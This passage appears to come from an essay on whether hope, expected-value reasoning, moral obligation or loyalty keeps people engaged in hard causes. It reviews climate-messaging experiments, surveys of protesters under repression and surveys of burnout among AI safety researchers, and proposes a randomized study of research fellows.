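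The figure of 0.40 may overstate the case for hope, because a person who is hopeful about her own actions probably also believes that they make a difference, and an expected-value calculation already includes that belief. Geiger and colleagues describe three experiments with American online workers in which the link between hope and engagement vanished or reversed after allowing for people's belief that action could work. But if hope leads people to notice what they can do, comparing only people with the same belief hides part of hope's effect.

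All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at a single moment, so they can't show which came first. Spending weekends with other campaigners, for example, may make someone more hopeful.

Experiments can better test whether hope increases engagement, because the experimenter decides who gets the hopeful message. Geiger and colleagues found 24 such studies, with 33 attempts to raise hope. On average, these attempts increased engagement by 0.08 of a standard deviation. If half the people who got no hopeful message scored above some level of engagement, about 53 per cent of those who got one would score above it.

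Messages that society could deal with climate change were the most common. Their average effect was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Messages about what the reader personally could do had an effect of 0.18, but there were only two. Two longer experiences, a training programme and a computer simulation, had a much larger effect of 0.49. However, neither was tested against a control group, and people who complete a training programme also learn skills and meet each other.

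The messages may have done little because they raised hope only slightly, by 0.31 of a standard deviation on average. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives an expected effect of about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. So a larger increase in hope might work well enough.

If hope drove engagement, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. This pattern appeared only when Geiger and colleagues included one extreme study. They suggest that hope may be a by-product. A message might convince people that they can help, and this belief might make them both more active and more hopeful.

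A less hopeful message is sometimes more effective. In a study by Armbruster, Manchanda and Vo, which the meta-analysis includes, Canadian university students supported climate policy most when they read about severe losses and then how people could prevent them. They felt more hopeful but supported the policy less when the same explanation came with a more positive description of the future. This fits Bovens's view that people need some fear as well as hope.

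The average effect was 0.19 in the seven comparisons that recorded what people did and 0.05 in the sixteen that recorded what they intended to do. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is slightly better for hope, since nothing here suggests that hope changes only what people say.

Some psychologists still view hope more favourably than the meta-analysis suggests they should. *All Hearts and Minds on Deck*, a review of hope's role in climate action, argues that hope motivates people by connecting the present with a future they want. It includes new analyses of a nationally representative American survey, but these are exploratory, which means they look for patterns rather than test a prediction made in advance. *With a little help from my friends* responds to the meta-analysis by considering whether support from other people is a better source of hope than short messages.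 If friends make a campaigner both more hopeful and more loyal, it will be hard to tell whether hope or loyalty keeps her campaigning.

### When success looks unlikely

Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren ran three experiments in settings where people saw less chance of any change than in climate campaigning, where people can at least expect partial success. In one, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, persuading people that their group could act effectively did not make them more willing to act. In another, on gun reform, believing in the group's effectiveness made participants more motivated to act only if the experimenters had also given them hope that things could change, according to Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*.

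Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren's experiments show that people need to think change is possible before they act on their group's strength, but not that a hopeful person will do more than a less hopeful one who gives the same odds. Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren treat hope as depending mainly on whether change is possible, and anybody who followed an expected-value calculation would behave in the same way. Suppose a well-run campaign would add 10 percentage points to the chance of reform if politicians are open to persuasion, and nothing if they aren't. A supporter who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are should expect the campaign to add 6 points. If she puts that chance at 2 per cent, she should expect it to add 0.2 of a point, and it hardly matters to her how well the campaign is run.

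In *Against the odds*, Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt (2019) investigated support for climate action in two studies to learn why people sometimes act when success is improbable. They argue that if people are personally invested in a cause, their hope rises sharply as soon as a good outcome becomes possible, even while it remains unlikely.

Hope may not rise in step with probability. Going from no chance of survival to a 3 per cent chance might raise a researcher's hope far more than going from 50 per cent to 53, although both changes add the same expected value. Hope would then be most useful to pessimists, who get little motivation from the small probabilities they assign to survival. But it might also be a poor guide to the odds, because a researcher whose hope rises sharply at a bare possibility could feel much the same at 3 per cent as at 0.03 per cent.

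People who want to feel hope may not be able to. *The quest for hope* reports on 429 Palestinians living under occupation in the West Bank, who were surveyed twice. When they faced setbacks, they wanted to feel hope for social change, but only those who strongly believed in their group's ability to act managed to feel it. This is a problem for Pettit's advice, because a researcher who no longer thinks her field can achieve anything may need hope the most and be the least able to produce it. She might do better to start with a project that restores her confidence in the work.

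### Protesters under repression

Protesters in some countries risk arrest, injury or death, and have little reason to expect the government to give way. In *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2020), Ayanian, Tausch and colleagues surveyed 305 protesters in Russia, 296 in Turkey, 136 in Ukraine and 115 in Hong Kong. They asked, among other things, whether protest would achieve its political goals, whether it would strengthen the movement, and whether the protesters felt morally obliged to take part. They compared the answers with the protesters' intentions to protest in future, allowing for how much each had protested before.

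Across the four surveys, people who thought protest would achieve its political goals were no more willing to take part than people who doubted it, after controlling for the other motives. People who felt a stronger moral obligation were more willing. An increase of one standard deviation in obligation went with an increase of 0.30 in intention. Identification with the movement, outrage and the belief that protest would strengthen the movement also predicted greater willingness.

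Among these protesters, those who thought the risks were higher tended to be more willing to protest, partly because they were angrier and identified more closely with the movement. Ayanian and Tausch had already seen the importance of obligation when they interviewed Egyptian activists during the uprising of 2011 and the coup of 2013. One activist, who had been ready to die for a goal the other protesters shared, said that sharing it "gives that sense of obligation".

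These results support the view that duty and loyalty can keep people going at poor odds, but they don't show that the protesters expected to fail. Everyone surveyed might have thought success was possible and hoped for it. Ayanian and colleagues compared people who had more faith in success with people who had less, and did not test hope as a motive.

The protesters also cared about results. They were more willing to act if they thought protest would build a stronger movement, which Ayanian and colleagues describe as strategic. A defender of expected value could say the protesters were working to improve the chance of a later victory, while Norlock might say they had found a smaller goal they could reach, and the surveys fit either description.

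Faith in success may also matter more than the combined figures indicate. If it leads people to identify with the movement, comparing only people who identify with it equally will hide that effect. In Russia, though, confidence seems to have made some people less willing to take part, because those who expected political success felt less obliged to. Perhaps they thought others would win without them.

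The surveys reached people who were already involved in protest, and probably missed many who had despaired and stopped. Ayanian and colleagues accept that repression may eventually become so severe that activists lose hope. They also measured intentions rather than participation, although they cite work by Sabucedo and colleagues in which moral obligation was the strongest predictor of actually taking part. In democracies, where protest is safer, earlier research has generally found that people are more likely to act if they think their group can succeed. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (2025), a review of the field, treats motives as only part of the explanation, alongside features of the group and its society.

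### People who work on AI safety

Much less is known about AI safety researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. They generally did not think research was on track to solve the alignment problem before AI matched human abilities across the board. They were working on it anyway, so optimism about the field can't explain why most of them stayed.

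However, only about 40 per cent of respondents had worked on alignment for two years or more. AE Studio found them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who had given up on the field were less likely to see the invitation. Someone can also doubt that research will solve alignment and still expect humanity to survive, perhaps because they think governments will stop the most dangerous projects. AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment, so it had an interest in finding that the usual ones were falling short, though it published its data for others to check.

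In a more recent survey, Spencer Greenberg's team asked people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes about the strain of their work. Rodriguez (2026) summarises a June 2026 interview in which Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered each question. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 post, reports that 68 per cent had difficulty switching off from work, 59 per cent reported burnout, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey also found that 29 per cent reported hopelessness or depression.

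Burnout was therefore about twice as common as hopelessness. A senior manager quoted in the post suspects that people burn out even without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. If so, expected-value reasoning may motivate some people too much. A researcher who weighs every free evening against the value of human survival will find it hard to justify resting. Including the harm from burnout would improve her calculation, but hope wouldn't necessarily help her, since she already has enough reasons to work.

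According to the post, the survey was small, people chose whether to take part, and it covered more than AI safety. Similar strain is common in other careers. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many of them had insecure jobs and worked long hours, as many people in AI safety do. When safety researchers think of leaving, these working conditions may therefore be as much a reason as pessimism about the odds.

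None of this work tests whether hope makes AI safety researchers try harder, do better research or stay longer. The post's author plans to interview people in the field, but the planned topic is how AI safety work has affected their relationships with family, friends and former colleagues.

### From donations and protests to careers

The evidence from other groups may not apply to research careers. Giving 20 kronor takes a minute, and 21 of the 24 experiments in the climate meta-analysis measured engagement immediately after the attempt to raise hope, so they can only show whether a hopeful message has an immediate effect. Pettit, however, recommends hope mainly for getting through months or years of discouraging news. A small lasting effect could matter more to a career than a large one that faded overnight. A message that cheers people up today might also leave them more disappointed next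 year.

The work also differs, because a protest benefits from almost everyone who turns up, while a researcher must also notice when her idea is wrong. Even if a sense of obligation gets people to protest, it may not help them choose experiments, and could make an experiment harder to abandon.

The participants also differ. Most of the climate studies sampled students or the general public, who are often worried about the climate but not very active. Only one sampled committed activists, from the British movement Extinction Rebellion. Hope might help more when people have already decided to act and are struggling to continue, or it might help less, because those who depended on it may have already dropped out.

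### A study that would separate the positions

Training fellowships would be a good place to test these ideas because they take in many new AI safety researchers at once. People who run such programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research places in 2026. Several programmes could recruit 800 fellows and randomly divide them into four groups, each of which would spend half an hour a week on a different exercise for six months.

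- The hope group would picture their projects succeeding and look for ways around the obstacles.
- The calculation group would estimate how much their projects add to the chance of survival, and what that is worth.
- The loyalty group would agree on deadlines with a colleague who needs their results.
- The comparison group would keep a diary of their work.

In two experiments, with 413 and 440 participants, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues tested how imagining a utopian or dystopian future affects climate action through hope and fear. The experiments are a partial model for the hope exercise, in which the fellows would do something similar, but repeatedly and about their own work.

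Before and after the six months, every fellow would state her credence in human survival and estimate how much difference her own project makes. She would also say how often she imagines success, how it makes her feel, and how far she organises her week around it. It is important to ask about these separately because, if the hope exercise also raised people's credences, a good result might be due to optimism. The fellows could also bet small sums on results they can check, such as whether a tool will work by June, which might reveal the hidden optimism Bloom suspects in some pessimists.

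Two years later, the organisers would check who was still in the field. Outside reviewers, who didn't know which exercise each fellow had done, would judge the quality of the fellows' research and say which projects the fellows should have dropped. The fellows would also choose between imaginary projects with stated odds.

| Claim | What the study should find if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| The calculation is all the motive people need | The hope group stays no longer and works no better than the calculation group |
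| People with limited willpower need hope in particular | The hope group stays longer than all the others, especially among fellows who tend to put things off |
| Loyalty can replace hope | The loyalty group does as well as the hope group, and both do better than the comparison group |
| Hope distorts judgment | The hope group continues with more projects that the reviewers would have dropped |

The imaginary projects would test Rioux's claim that hopeful people give more weight to unlikely successes. If the hope group preferred long shots at the same stated odds, she would be right about how hope works. But the experiment couldn't show whether that preference is rational, which is what Rioux and defenders of expected value disagree about.

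With 200 people in each group, the study would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase from 80 to 90 per cent in the share of fellows who stay. It would probably miss an effect as small as the average in the climate experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.08 of a standard deviation takes about 2,450 people per group, or nearly 10,000 across all groups. A 2025 estimate put the staff of organisations devoted to AI safety at only about 1,100 full-time equivalents. But someone who goes by expected value should care about effects too small for the study to detect. If hope made a researcher 1 per cent more effective over a career expected to save 8,000 lives, it would save another 80 in expectation.

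The fellows would know which exercise they were doing, and some in the hope group might say they felt hopeful to please the organisers. They would be less likely to stay in the field for two years for that reason, so records of who stayed would be more reliable than the fellows' reports of their feelings.

The study could also follow fellows who change their minds after bad news about AI. Some would think survival less likely but still believe that their projects helped as much as before. Others would decide that their own projects no longer made much difference. If the expected-value calculation is what keeps people working, the second group should be much more likely to leave than the first. This comparison would be less conclusive than the main experiment because the changes of mind would not be randomly assigned. But if many fellows in the first group left because they despaired of survival,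 the calculation alone was not enough to keep them.
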